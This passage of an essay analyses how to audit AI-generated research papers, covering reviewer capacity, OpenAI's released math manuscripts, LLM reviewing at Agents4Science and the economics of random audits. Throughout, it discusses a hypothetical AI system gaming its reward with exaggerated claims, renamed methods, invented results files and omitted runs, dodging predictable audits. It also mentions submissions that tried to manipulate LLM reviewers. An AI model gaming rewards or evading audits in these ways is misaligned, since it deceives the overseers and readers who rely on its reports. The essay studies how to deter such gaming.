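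If reviewers choose papers at random, their chance of catching a given gamed paper is a × d, the audit rate times the detection rate. With a detection rate of 0.3, that chance is about 2.5%. The developer could raise a by halving the time per paper and auditing 167 a week, but faster reviewers probably miss more, which would lower d.

### More papers and fewer willing reviewers

Human research was already growing faster than reviewers could handle before AI systems could write whole papers. Submissions to NeurIPS grew by about 18% a year, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Submissions to Organization Science, a management journal, rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to Elsevier grew by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. For much of the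 twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by only about 4–6% a year.

AI probably explains a good deal of this growth, though machine learning has also attracted many more researchers. Achim cites an estimate by Kusumegi and colleagues that scientists produce between 24% and 89% more manuscripts after they start using LLMs, depending on the field and the researcher.

Reviewers have become harder to recruit. Achim also cites eight years of data from a large submission system, in which journals more than doubled the review invitations they sent. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. These changes roughly cancel out, so the number of accepted invitations may hardly have grown.

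Authors can fall behind on their own work too. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review what their agents produced in a few weeks. They point out that peer review assumes the author has already checked the paper, so if the author hasn't, the reviewer is the first person to check it.

### What reviewers miss

Reviewers can miss errors even when they read a paper. Medical researchers have tested this by planting errors in manuscripts. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers …* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper, and reviewers commented on two of them on average. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers. Reviewers found about three per paper, and training made little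 difference.

These trials measured the share of errors that reviewers found, not d. A reviewer who spots two serious errors out of eight may still reject the paper, so the detection rate for a very bad paper could be well above a quarter. But a gamed paper may have only one important fault, such as an old method under a new name, and a reviewer who misses it will pass the paper.

Reviewers also miss faults that would take minutes to check. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, searched the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and reported at least 100 fabricated citations in about 50 of them. GPTZero also sells a citation checker, so it has a commercial interest in finding such cases. Even if GPTZero is right about every case, only about 1% of the accepted papers are affected, and those papers can still have sound results. The count mainly suggests that reviewers rarely look up references.

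### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on GitHub, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At six hours per manuscript, the 50 imaginary reviewers would need almost nine weeks to review them all. That estimate is very optimistic, because some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages (Xie, 2026, *What the Machine Invented*).

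OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

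Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the errors that led to the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit. Only the first account, if correct, would be evidence that outside reviewers can catch such errors quickly.

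Mathematicians have since reported mostly spot checks and first impressions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

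Readers disagree about how well the manuscripts are written. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of them unreadable and says a journal would reject them without review. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. An unreadable proof may still be correct, but it takes far longer to review.

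Xie's survey covers 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are prominent. An AI system read each family's manuscripts, picked out the main ideas and compared them with earlier work. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns, the same fault as in the "target diffusion" paper. But Xie calls the novelty judgments provisional and did not verify the proofs, so the survey is more useful for choosing what to read first than for judging the manuscripts' claims.

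*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints after OpenAI's internal review had missed them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. The preprints may or may not belong to the October release.

In another case, OSVerify found an error in a draft proof that had passed twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems. The proof was of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. These are selected case studies, so they don't give a detection rate, but they fit the earlier point that repeating similar audits adds little. Experts still had to confirm what OSVerify found, so better AI auditors can add to people's work as well as reduce it.

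Lean can save much more time. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42% of the release's main results have Lean formalisations. When Lean accepts a proof, a person doesn't need to follow every step and can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. In a different collection of AI-written results, Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements a person had to check were only a small fraction of the formal proof.

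Someone still has to compare the paper with its Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper don't match the Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. If Hansen is right, readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof were relying on a check of a different solution.

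In early December, OpenAI added six more preprints to the repository, on the four-dimensional smooth Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. They come to about 465 pages, and IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reports that no independent mathematician had publicly confirmed them.

### When a score decides what people read

When human reviewers can't read every paper, one obvious option is to have AI reviewers screen them first. Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for research by AI agents, did this, as Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three LLMs scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. Each of the 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who didn't see the LLMs' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. The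 remaining 174 complete papers got no expert review.

The three LLMs scored papers very differently, with averages of 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A paper with a 6 from Gemini needed only a 3 from each of the others to reach the threshold. Among the 79 papers that experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 2.73 points, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. One Gemini review described a paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left some experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results. An author who learned how to get high scores from the most lenient LLM could therefore get a mediocre paper in front of an expert.

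Newer models may flatter authors less, but the design has another weakness. The experts saw only high-scoring papers, so nobody knows how many good ones the LLMs rejected. The organisers could have estimated this by also sending the experts a few randomly chosen low-scoring papers.

The organisers ran two automated checks on all 253 papers. One flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of them. The other found two papers containing attempts to manipulate the LLM reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. Checks like these take almost no expert time, so there is little reason to limit them to high-scoring papers.

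Sorting by score has a mixed effect on gaming. Suppose 100 of the imaginary system's 1,000 weekly papers are gamed, and gaming makes a paper three times as likely to be among the 83 that reviewers read. Suppose also that reviewers catch 30% of the gamed papers they read and never reject a sound one.

| How the developer chooses the 83 papers | Gamed papers read | Gamed papers caught | Gamed share of papers that pass |
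|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.3 | 2.5 | 7% |
| By novelty score | 20.8 | 6.2 | 19% |

Choosing by score catches more than twice as many gamed papers, because it sends reviewers to the papers where gaming has raised the score. But if the developer publishes whatever passes, 19% of the published papers are gamed, almost double their share of the original 1,000. Gamed papers also displace many sound papers with lower scores. Sorting by score is therefore a reasonable way to look for gaming, but it is a poor way to choose what to publish unless reviewers catch far more than 30% of the gaming.

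### A model of the bottleneck

Achim's paper models what happens to peer review when research becomes easier to produce. Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor doesn't. Each researcher chooses a paper's scope, x, roughly how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor sees the scope and uses it to set the depth of the review, r. Reviewers are volunteers, and they give more time when each hour establishes more scientific value.

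In one version of the model, the expected value that a review establishes is

v = π × (1 − e^(−λr))

Here π is the chance that the paper contains a good idea, and λ is how quickly a review turns up decisive evidence. If λ is 1, a review of depth 1 confirms 63% of good ideas and one of depth 2 confirms 86%. The planned reviewing time is x × r, so a paper with twice the scope takes twice as long to review at the same depth.

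An editor can infer something about a paper's quality from its scope as long as ambitious papers take a lot of work, because strong researchers find that work worthwhile and weaker ones mostly don't. When AI makes ambitious papers easy to produce, weaker researchers can imitate them. An editor might once have taken the physics derivation in the "target diffusion" paper, for example, as a sign that its author had spent weeks on it. Achim cites evidence that this is already happening to writing style. Manuscripts written with an LLM's help are less likely to be published when their prose is more sophisticated, while those written without one are more likely to be.

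The editor can respond by requiring still more scope, but reviewers then have more to check. The editor can also have ambitious papers reviewed less deeply than they deserve and modest ones more deeply. This discourages imitation because authors in the model benefit from deeper review. Either way, reviewers establish less in an hour than they would if the editor knew which papers were good.

Achim's main result is that beyond some level of technology, reviewers' time and total verified knowledge both stop growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. Both do fall whenever the need to deter imitation still limits what the editor can achieve. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same technology would never reduce either.

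Reviewers make the loss worse by giving fewer hours when they expect less value from each hour. In a simple case where the burden of reviewing grows with the square of the hours, reviewers give time in proportion to the value they expect per hour. If that value fell by a fifth, the 50 imaginary reviewers would give 400 hours a week instead of 500 and audit 67 papers instead of 83.

The most questionable assumption is that AI makes research easier to produce without making it easier to review. AI auditors already do some of the reviewing, although the effort needed to check a claim varies a lot with the kind of claim. Achim accepts that better tools and better information about quality before the review starts would ease the bottleneck.

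The model also fits journals better than AI developers in one respect, since salaried auditors are less likely to stop work because the papers have got worse. But it may be too optimistic about AI systems, because its researchers benefit only from the value that a review establishes, whereas the imaginary system receives its novelty reward before anyone has reviewed the paper.

### Flooding a conference

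Large numbers of bad papers can also help other papers get accepted. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, call this "denominator gaming". Suppose a conference always accepts a fixed share of submissions, α. Someone sends in N_a worthless AI-generated papers alongside N_h papers by people, and reviewers reject all the worthless ones. The acceptance rate for the human papers becomes

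α × (1 + N_a / N_h)

For example, a conference that accepts 25% of 10,000 human papers takes 2,500. If 2,000 junk papers also arrive, and it rejects them all but still accepts 25% of the total, it takes 3,000 human papers, or 30% of them. It would otherwise have rejected the extra 500. Whoever sent the junk gains if some of their own borderline papers are among those 500, and the reviewers have 2,000 more papers to read.

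Acceptance rates look stable enough for this to work. Shan and colleagues calculate that the NeurIPS rate averaged 25.5% from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. (They put 2025 submissions at over 30,000, not the 21,575 given earlier, but the argument doesn't depend on the total.) Still, a stable rate in normal years doesn't show that organisers would keep to it during an obvious flood of junk submissions. They could remove the junk first and apply the rate to what remained. Shan and colleagues describe a possible attack and don't claim to have observed one.

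A developer can create the same problem without a conference by publishing the top 10% of each week's papers. The imaginary system could then get 200 of its usual papers published instead of 100 by writing another 1,000 terrible ones. A fixed quality standard would prevent this, though the system might learn to game the standard.

Conferences turned to submission caps in autumn 2026. A cap limits N_a directly and protects reviewers' time if organisers can tell who is behind each paper. An alternative in Achim's model is to charge submission fees that depend on a paper's scope. In an example with two types of researcher and very low production costs, these fees remove the loss caused by imitation.

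A developer can avoid a conference's cap altogether by publishing in its own repository, as OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts.

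## Is a research claim always cheaper to make than to check?

A developer who can't recruit more reviewers can still try to shorten each audit. The earlier example assumed six hours per paper, but the actual time depends mostly on what the auditor wants to establish. Looking up a reference can take seconds, while testing a finding on new data can take months.

### Five checks and their costs

| Check | What a pass establishes | Evidence on cost |
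|---|---|---|
| Looking up a reference | The cited work exists | Low enough for software to screen thousands of papers, though doubtful cases need more work |
| Checking a formal proof by machine | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Hours for one very long proof, plus a person's time to compare the statement with the paper |
| Rerunning the code | The original files produce the reported numbers | Often little work if the authors shared everything, and much more if they didn't |
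| Replicating the experiment | The finding holds with new data or newly written code | Hours of an agent's time for new code; large teams of people for new data |
| Searching for prior art | No earlier version turned up in the places searched | No natural stopping point, so the cost depends on how far the auditor goes |

Checking OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof by machine took much less time than finding it. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. OpenAI gave no dollar figure, but one outside estimate is that the run would have cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars. Mathematicians took longer than either step and were still reviewing the 166-page report later that month, partly to confirm that the Lean statement matched the claim.

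Replication with new data is expensive, but unlike a rerun, it can expose a finding that came from a lucky sample. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 published claims with new evidence, and 151 (55.1%) gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* that large projects to reproduce or replicate published work occupy hundreds of trained researchers and still cover a negligible share of the literature.

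Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that reviewers can sometimes form a first opinion of a paper's novelty from the abstract and their knowledge of the field, whereas checking whether its claims hold means tracing long chains of reasoning. A first opinion can be easier to form, but it can also be wrong, as when Si and colleagues' reviewers failed to recognise a copied proposal.

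### When checking costs more

Ma's main argument is that AI has made plausible papers much easier to write but not comparably easier to check. An author works out once how the evidence supports each claim, then writes it up as prose, and every reader who wants to verify the paper has to reconstruct that reasoning. An AI system may never have worked out how the evidence supports the claims, in which case there is no reasoning for the reader to reconstruct.

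Researchers had trouble checking each other's work long before AI systems wrote papers. In 2018, Victoria Stodden and colleagues reported that they could reproduce the findings of only 26% of 204 papers from the journal *Science*. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026), Miske, Abatayo and colleagues randomly sampled 600 papers from 62 journals. Only 24% of the papers had data available. The team assessed 143 papers, including some whose datasets they had to rebuild, and reproduced 53.6% of them exactly and 73.5% at least approximately.

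The two studies' figures, 26% and 53.6%, have different denominators, so they shouldn't be read as progress. The first is a share of all 204 papers, while the second leaves out the papers that the team never assessed, mostly for lack of data. Exact reproductions make up about 13% of all 600 papers in the second study.

The accepted manuscript of the *Nature* study, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, shows how much depends on what authors share:

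| What the team had | Papers (approximate) | Reproduced exactly | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 83 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Data only | 22 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Original sources, from which they rebuilt the dataset | 40 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

With both data and code, the team could reproduce 62.6% of papers with little effort beyond running the code. Authors who share both may also be more careful, so sharing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

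*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) is less open to this objection because it compares two starting points for the same articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. It reports that 67 teams fully reproduced 58.2% of articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The teams often found the final analysis easy to run, but had more trouble working out how the original researchers had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded.

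Machine learning has the same problem. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, the team chose the cheapest experiment that would still support the main claim. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and trained model weights. Without the weights, the best rate was 27%, and without the code it was 15%.

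Lack of computing power didn't hold the agents back, since failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. No paper's budget exceeded 96 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which costs $192 at the study's price of $2 an hour. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole method without testing any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't give the task to any OpenAI or Anthropic model, and stronger agents would probably do better. Still, the price of a rerun can be hard to predict, because only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough information for the team to estimate the computing needed directly from the text.

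### When checking costs less

An author has to get every essential step right, but an auditor can reject a claim after finding one decisive flaw. For example, the ICML paper understated how many parameters its method trained, and its auditor could refute the claim by examining the released model, without repeating any of the training.

This advantage applies only to rejecting papers. To approve one, an auditor has to rule out every serious flaw, and nobody knows at the start whether a paper will be approved or rejected. Most auditing effort therefore goes to sound papers and to gamed papers whose faults are hard to find.

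Agents have made reruns much easier, at least for papers with good files. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied an LLM to the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, while earlier large studies covered dozens or hundreds. In 496 articles, the LLM also found ways to make a calculation more than ten times faster, which would speed up the next rerun. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

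But the LLM flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78% of the total. Many of these discrepancies may be trivial, and deciding which ones matter takes further work. When a rerun costs very little, that work can easily become the largest part of the total cost.

Kohler and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 48 social science papers by writing the analysis without the original code. The agents got each paper's data and a description of its methods, with the results removed. The original code averaged 5,599 lines per paper. For the three best agents, 85–91% of the estimated effects had the same sign as in the paper, whereas always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the best agent's estimates were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published estimate, which is roughly a 95% confidence interval.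 These figures exclude effects the agents failed to estimate.

Other researchers had already verified that all 48 papers were reproducible, so for an auditor the remaining estimates, somewhat less than 20% for the best agent, are false alarms. Kohler and colleagues trace most of the errors to papers that left out details, such as which number in the data stands for Democrats, though human checkers confirmed only 33 of 49 such diagnoses. The best agent also used far more computing and time than the others. Repeating an audit would help identify some false alarms, because when two agents repeated their work, 25–32% of the paired estimates differed by more than 1.96 standard errors.

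In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had a coding agent rebuild the methods of four papers without the original code. The agent worked on each paper three times, and each of the 12 runs took between 1.2 and 13.0 hours. It listed 158 results to reproduce and eventually marked all of them as matched.

Those hours are encouraging because they replace work that might take a person days or weeks. But the study doesn't show that the method would catch a false paper. Three of the four papers present well-known methods, which the model had probably seen other people implement, and Bilionis co-wrote the fourth. Agents that stopped early received queued prompts to continue until they had matched every result. This makes sense for replicating a sound paper, but an auditor who keeps trying until the numbers agree is likely to approve some papers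 that should fail.

### Two papers that took days to judge

A developer can rerun an experiment successfully and still not know whether the research was worth doing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents received the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each paper, they had six days, $3,000 of credit and time on GPUs (the chips used to train AI models). The researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agents' papers as they would for a conference, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

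The graders needed days to reach these verdicts and drew on months of work on the same questions, which is why the study covered only two papers. The agents had spent less than half their credit, or roughly $1,000 to $1,200 per paper before the cost of the GPUs. A few days of an expert's time could easily cost more than that. Rerunning the code would have cost much less, but it would have given the wrong impression because all the results were reproducible.

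Some of the faults didn't take months of experience to see. One agent had tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data from a model's internal signals, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal could work. AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the experts, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. But because both papers were poor, we can't tell from this test whether an AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. We still need an expert's judgment to find out when an AI reviewer can be trusted.

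### Checking four claims out of 16

An auditor can also save time by checking only some of a paper's claims. Suppose a paper makes 16 claims, about the average in the ICML reproduction challenge, and one is false. An auditor who checks four at random has a 4/16, or 25%, chance of reaching the false one. Checking eight raises the chance to 50%. If two of the 16 claims are false, the chance that four checks reach at least one is

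1 − (14 × 13 × 12 × 11) / (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) = 45%

Now suppose all 16 claims take equally long to check and the auditor always recognises a false one. The 50 imaginary reviewers can check every claim in 83 papers a week, or four claims in each of 333. With 1,000 papers a week, the chance of catching a given gamed paper is:

| False claims in the paper | 83 papers checked in full | 333 papers, four claims each |
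|---|---|---|
| One | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Two | 8.3% | 15% |

Checking only some of the claims in each paper lets auditors cover more papers. This makes no difference if each gamed paper contains a single false claim, because the wider coverage exactly offsets the shallower audits. It helps when gaming affects several claims, as it probably would if a system exaggerated throughout a paper. In practice, the advantage would be smaller, because an auditor has to read the paper and install its software before checking any claim.

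Auditors also have to choose claims unpredictably. If they always check the claims that are cheapest to check, false claims about expensive experiments can go undetected, and training on the audit results would reward the system for putting false claims there. A developer can reduce this risk by drawing claims at random after the system has submitted the paper. Some of those claims will be expensive to check, so the average cost per claim will be higher than if auditors picked the cheapest ones.

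### Making the producer pay

Ma proposes shifting some of the work of checking to the author, who would publish a "blueprint" along with the paper. This is a diagram of the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions that shows which items support or contradict others. Ma took the idea from a tool mathematicians use to divide a long proof into small pieces before formalising it in Lean. A blueprint lets a reader examine the argument one piece at a time, but it doesn't prove anything.

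In the memory gate paper, for example, a blueprint could link the claimed 2.4-point gain to the two runs behind it and to the assumption that they differed only in the gate. An auditor could then check the settings that reveal the unequal training without first reading the whole repository.

If a blueprint takes three hours to write and saves each auditor one hour, it saves time overall only once a fourth auditor uses it. For AI-generated papers, it could be worthwhile much sooner, because the AI system writes the blueprint and the time saved is that of human auditors, who are in short supply.

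One objection is that a system that games its reward can game the blueprint too. It can link a claim to a results file that it made up, or leave out the 37 runs that went badly. Writing the blueprint takes the system little effort, so the requirement wouldn't discourage weak papers the way weeks of human work once did.

Hans and Bilionis's experiment shows how a false match can pass without intent to deceive. Their agent had to link every result to the code, the settings and a recorded run, and software checked that these records were complete. But the agent also chose the standard for a match. When Hans and Bilionis applied fixed limits to 39 numerical results, two that the agent had marked as matched fell outside them. One had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%.

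A developer can make such records harder to game by having someone else set the standard, as Salunkhe and colleagues did before any of their agents started work. Tamper-evident logs would also help, because an invented run would have no log entry to link to. Neither measure tests novelty, and Ma, who designed blueprints to show whether the evidence supports a claim, leaves the work of checking novelty to other proposals.

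## How many papers must be audited before gaming stops paying?

The 50 imaginary reviewers can audit only 8.3% of the system's papers, so most gamed papers won't be audited. A low audit rate might still discourage gaming if the penalty for a flagged paper is much larger than the reward for a gamed one. How low the rate can go depends on the size of that penalty and on how well auditors can tell gamed papers from sound ones.

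### The break-even audit rate

Call whoever runs the research system and profits from its rewards the operator. Let w be the reward for a sound paper and g the extra reward for a gamed one. As before, a is the audit rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. A flag costs the operator L, which includes any reward the operator has to give back. On average, the operator gets:

sound paper: w − a × f × L

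gamed paper: w + g − a × d × L

Gaming stops paying when the gamed paper is worth less than the sound one. The w cancels, which leaves

a × (d − f) × L > g

or, solved for the audit rate,

a > g / [(d − f) × L]

False alarms weaken the threat of an audit because the operator is penalized for sound papers too. If auditors flagged sound and gamed papers equally often, the operator would not reduce its penalties by avoiding gaming.

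When g is 1, L is the number of successful gamed papers needed to make up for one flag. If L is 5, d is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the audit rate has to exceed 1 / (0.7 × 5), or about 29%. For the imaginary system, that means 286 audits a week, which would take about 170 reviewers instead of 50. If the audit rate stays at 8.3%, L has to rise to about 17.

With these values of d and f, the penalty for a flag, L, must exceed 1.43 to deter gaming, even if auditors examine every paper. An operator who only has to give back the extra reward (L = 1) therefore still comes out ahead by gaming.

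The audit rate needed rises quickly as the detection rate falls towards the false alarm rate, here fixed at 0.1:

| Detection rate, d | Audit rate needed if L = 5 | Penalty needed at an audit rate of 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 60 |
| 0.2 | Impossible | 120 |
| 0.1 | Impossible | No penalty is enough |

Luo and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what d and f might be in real audits. At an audit rate of 8.3%, the penalty would have to be 400 when their LLM auditor saw only the paper (d = 0.47, f = 0.44), but 25 would be enough when it also saw the logs and code (d = 0.78, f = 0.30). Requiring operators to hand over their logs could therefore deter gaming far more than hiring reviewers would.

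An audit rate below the break-even point can still deter some gaming, because some kinds of gaming gain less than others. At 8.3% with L = 5, the operator's average penalty for gaming is 0.29. This outweighs the 0.2 gained from a small exaggeration, but not the 1 gained from a renamed method.

### Criminals and ticket inspectors

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes to that person) than other uses of the same time and resources. Suppose the offence earns Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing F. The expected utility is

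p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into utility. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, this is just Y − pF, and the offence stops paying when pF exceeds Y. The audit condition has the same form, with a × d in place of p, plus a correction for false alarms.

Becker noticed that halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves pF unchanged, while the state saves money on police and courts. By this logic, the cheapest policy is to convict very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly. For the imaginary developer, that would mean raising L to 17 and hiring no more reviewers.

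One of Becker's own objections is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think the punishment is too harsh. Auditors might also hesitate. If a penalty of 17 caused d to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 for this reason while f stayed the same, the average loss from gaming would fall from 1 to 0.57, and gaming would again bring a net gain.

People may also respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. In his model, this implies that offenders like taking risks. If operators respond the same way, an 8.3% audit rate with a penalty of 17 would deter less than a 29% rate with a penalty of 5, though companies may weigh risks differently from these offenders.

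Becker's model treats the chance of conviction as a policy that the state sets, whereas *inspection games* are mathematical models in which the inspector also makes strategic choices. Much of the early work on these games concerned arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how best to use a limited number of inspections on a longer series of events. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered the possibility that the risk of detection won't deter a country unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Research audits also need consequences to deter gaming, since L is zero if nobody acts on the findings.

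Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simpler example, ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers have no financial reason to dodge the fare once the share of passengers checked reaches

fare / fine

If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, inspectors need to check one passenger in 20 to remove the profit from fare dodging. The audit condition reduces to the same calculation when detection is perfect and there are no false alarms. With g = 1 and L = 5, that gives an audit rate of 20%, and imperfect auditing raises it to 29%.

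A transport company whose passengers all paid could save money by sending its inspectors home, but passengers would then stop paying. In Avenhaus's model, the two sides settle at a point where some passengers still dodge the fare. Similarly, if a developer cut its audit budget after a few months of finding little gaming, the gaming could resume.

The inspector can break this cycle by committing to a policy in advance, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. In Avenhaus's arms control version, the inspector always inspects and announces how strict the inspection will be. Stricter inspections miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms, so the inspector does best by choosing the lowest false alarm rate that still deters violations. The announcement has to be credible, and a developer could make it so by paying an outside body in advance for a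 fixed number of audits and letting that body choose the papers.

### Measuring gaming takes fewer audits

Audits can also show how common gaming is, which takes far fewer of them. If a share s of the papers is gamed and auditors choose n papers at random, the chance of catching at least one gamed paper, ignoring false alarms, is

1 − (1 − s × d)^n

With 5% of papers gamed and a detection rate of 0.8, each audit has a 4% chance of catching a gamed paper. A 95% chance of catching at least one takes 74 audits, so the 83 that the hypothetical reviewers can do are enough. That requirement hardly changes if the system writes 10,000 papers a week instead of 1,000. But deterrence requires auditing a fixed share of papers, so it would take 2,860 audits instead of 286.

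The number of audits needed rises when gaming is rarer or auditors miss more of it. If only 1% of papers are gamed, it takes 373 audits. If 5% are gamed but d is 0.3, it takes 199.

Suppose the auditors examine 74 papers and find nothing. If d is 0.8, the developer can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the papers are gamed. But the system could still be producing 30 gamed papers a week, because at that rate the auditors would find nothing in about one sample in six. If d is only 0.3, the same result is compatible with a gamed share of up to about 13%. The result also provides no information about faults that the auditors can't recognise.

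False alarms make measurement much harder. With f at 0.1, auditors would wrongly flag about seven of 74 sound papers, so a clean sample would be very unlikely even with no gaming at all. If 5% of papers were gamed, they would flag about ten. The developer can estimate the gamed share from the share of papers flagged:

s = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

But the difference between seven flags and ten could easily be luck. A standard statistical test would need about 500 audits to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% gaming rate from no gaming. Having a second person check each flag usually takes less work than running that many audits, and it removes most of the false alarms.

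### Choosing which papers to audit

These calculations assume that auditors choose papers at random, but they would catch more gamed papers by focusing on suspicious ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 weekly papers are gamed and a screening program ranks 25 of those among the 100 most suspicious. Auditors who examine 83 of the 100 will catch about 17 gamed papers on average, compared with about three if they choose 83 at random from all 1,000.

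The other 25 gamed papers then face no audit. An operator who learns what the program looks for can keep every gamed paper out of the suspicious group, and then no penalty, however large, will matter. Munich's ticket inspectors had a similar problem. The city treasurer complained in 1997 that they brought in only about half what they cost, although the rate of checks was roughly what the model recommends. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

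Auditing the most suspicious papers is also a poor way to measure gaming. If auditors find a fault in a fifth of them, they cannot infer how many of the other papers are gamed.

Auditors could also check important papers more often, which makes sense for deterrence because there is usually more to gain from gaming a prominent claim. Suppose g is 3 for the 100 papers that make headline claims and 0.5 for the other 900. With L = 5 and the original detection and false alarm rates, auditors need to examine 86% of the headline papers and 14% of the rest, or 214 papers in all. A single rate high enough to deter gaming in both groups would require 857 audits. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put more effort into areas where there is more to gain from cheating, and cheating also concentrates in those areas.

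Auditors should still choose at random within each group, so that nobody can predict which papers they will examine. The groups also need clear definitions, since an operator could avoid the higher audit rate by presenting a headline claim as a minor one.

A developer with 83 audits a week can combine these methods. Randomly sampling 74 papers every week would leave nine audits for suspicious or important papers. Spreading the random sample over four weeks would take 19 audits a week and leave 64. The developer would then learn about a rise in gaming up to a month later, but would catch more gamed papers in the meantime.

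### Two proposals for random audits

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, propose that conferences audit a random selection of papers after accepting them. Auditors might rerun the code, check the comparison methods or validate a theorem. The proposal, published in January, rests on a model of what happens when claims arrive faster than reviewers can verify them. The pressure on reviewers is

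Λ = (claims per week × cost of checking each one) / checking capacity

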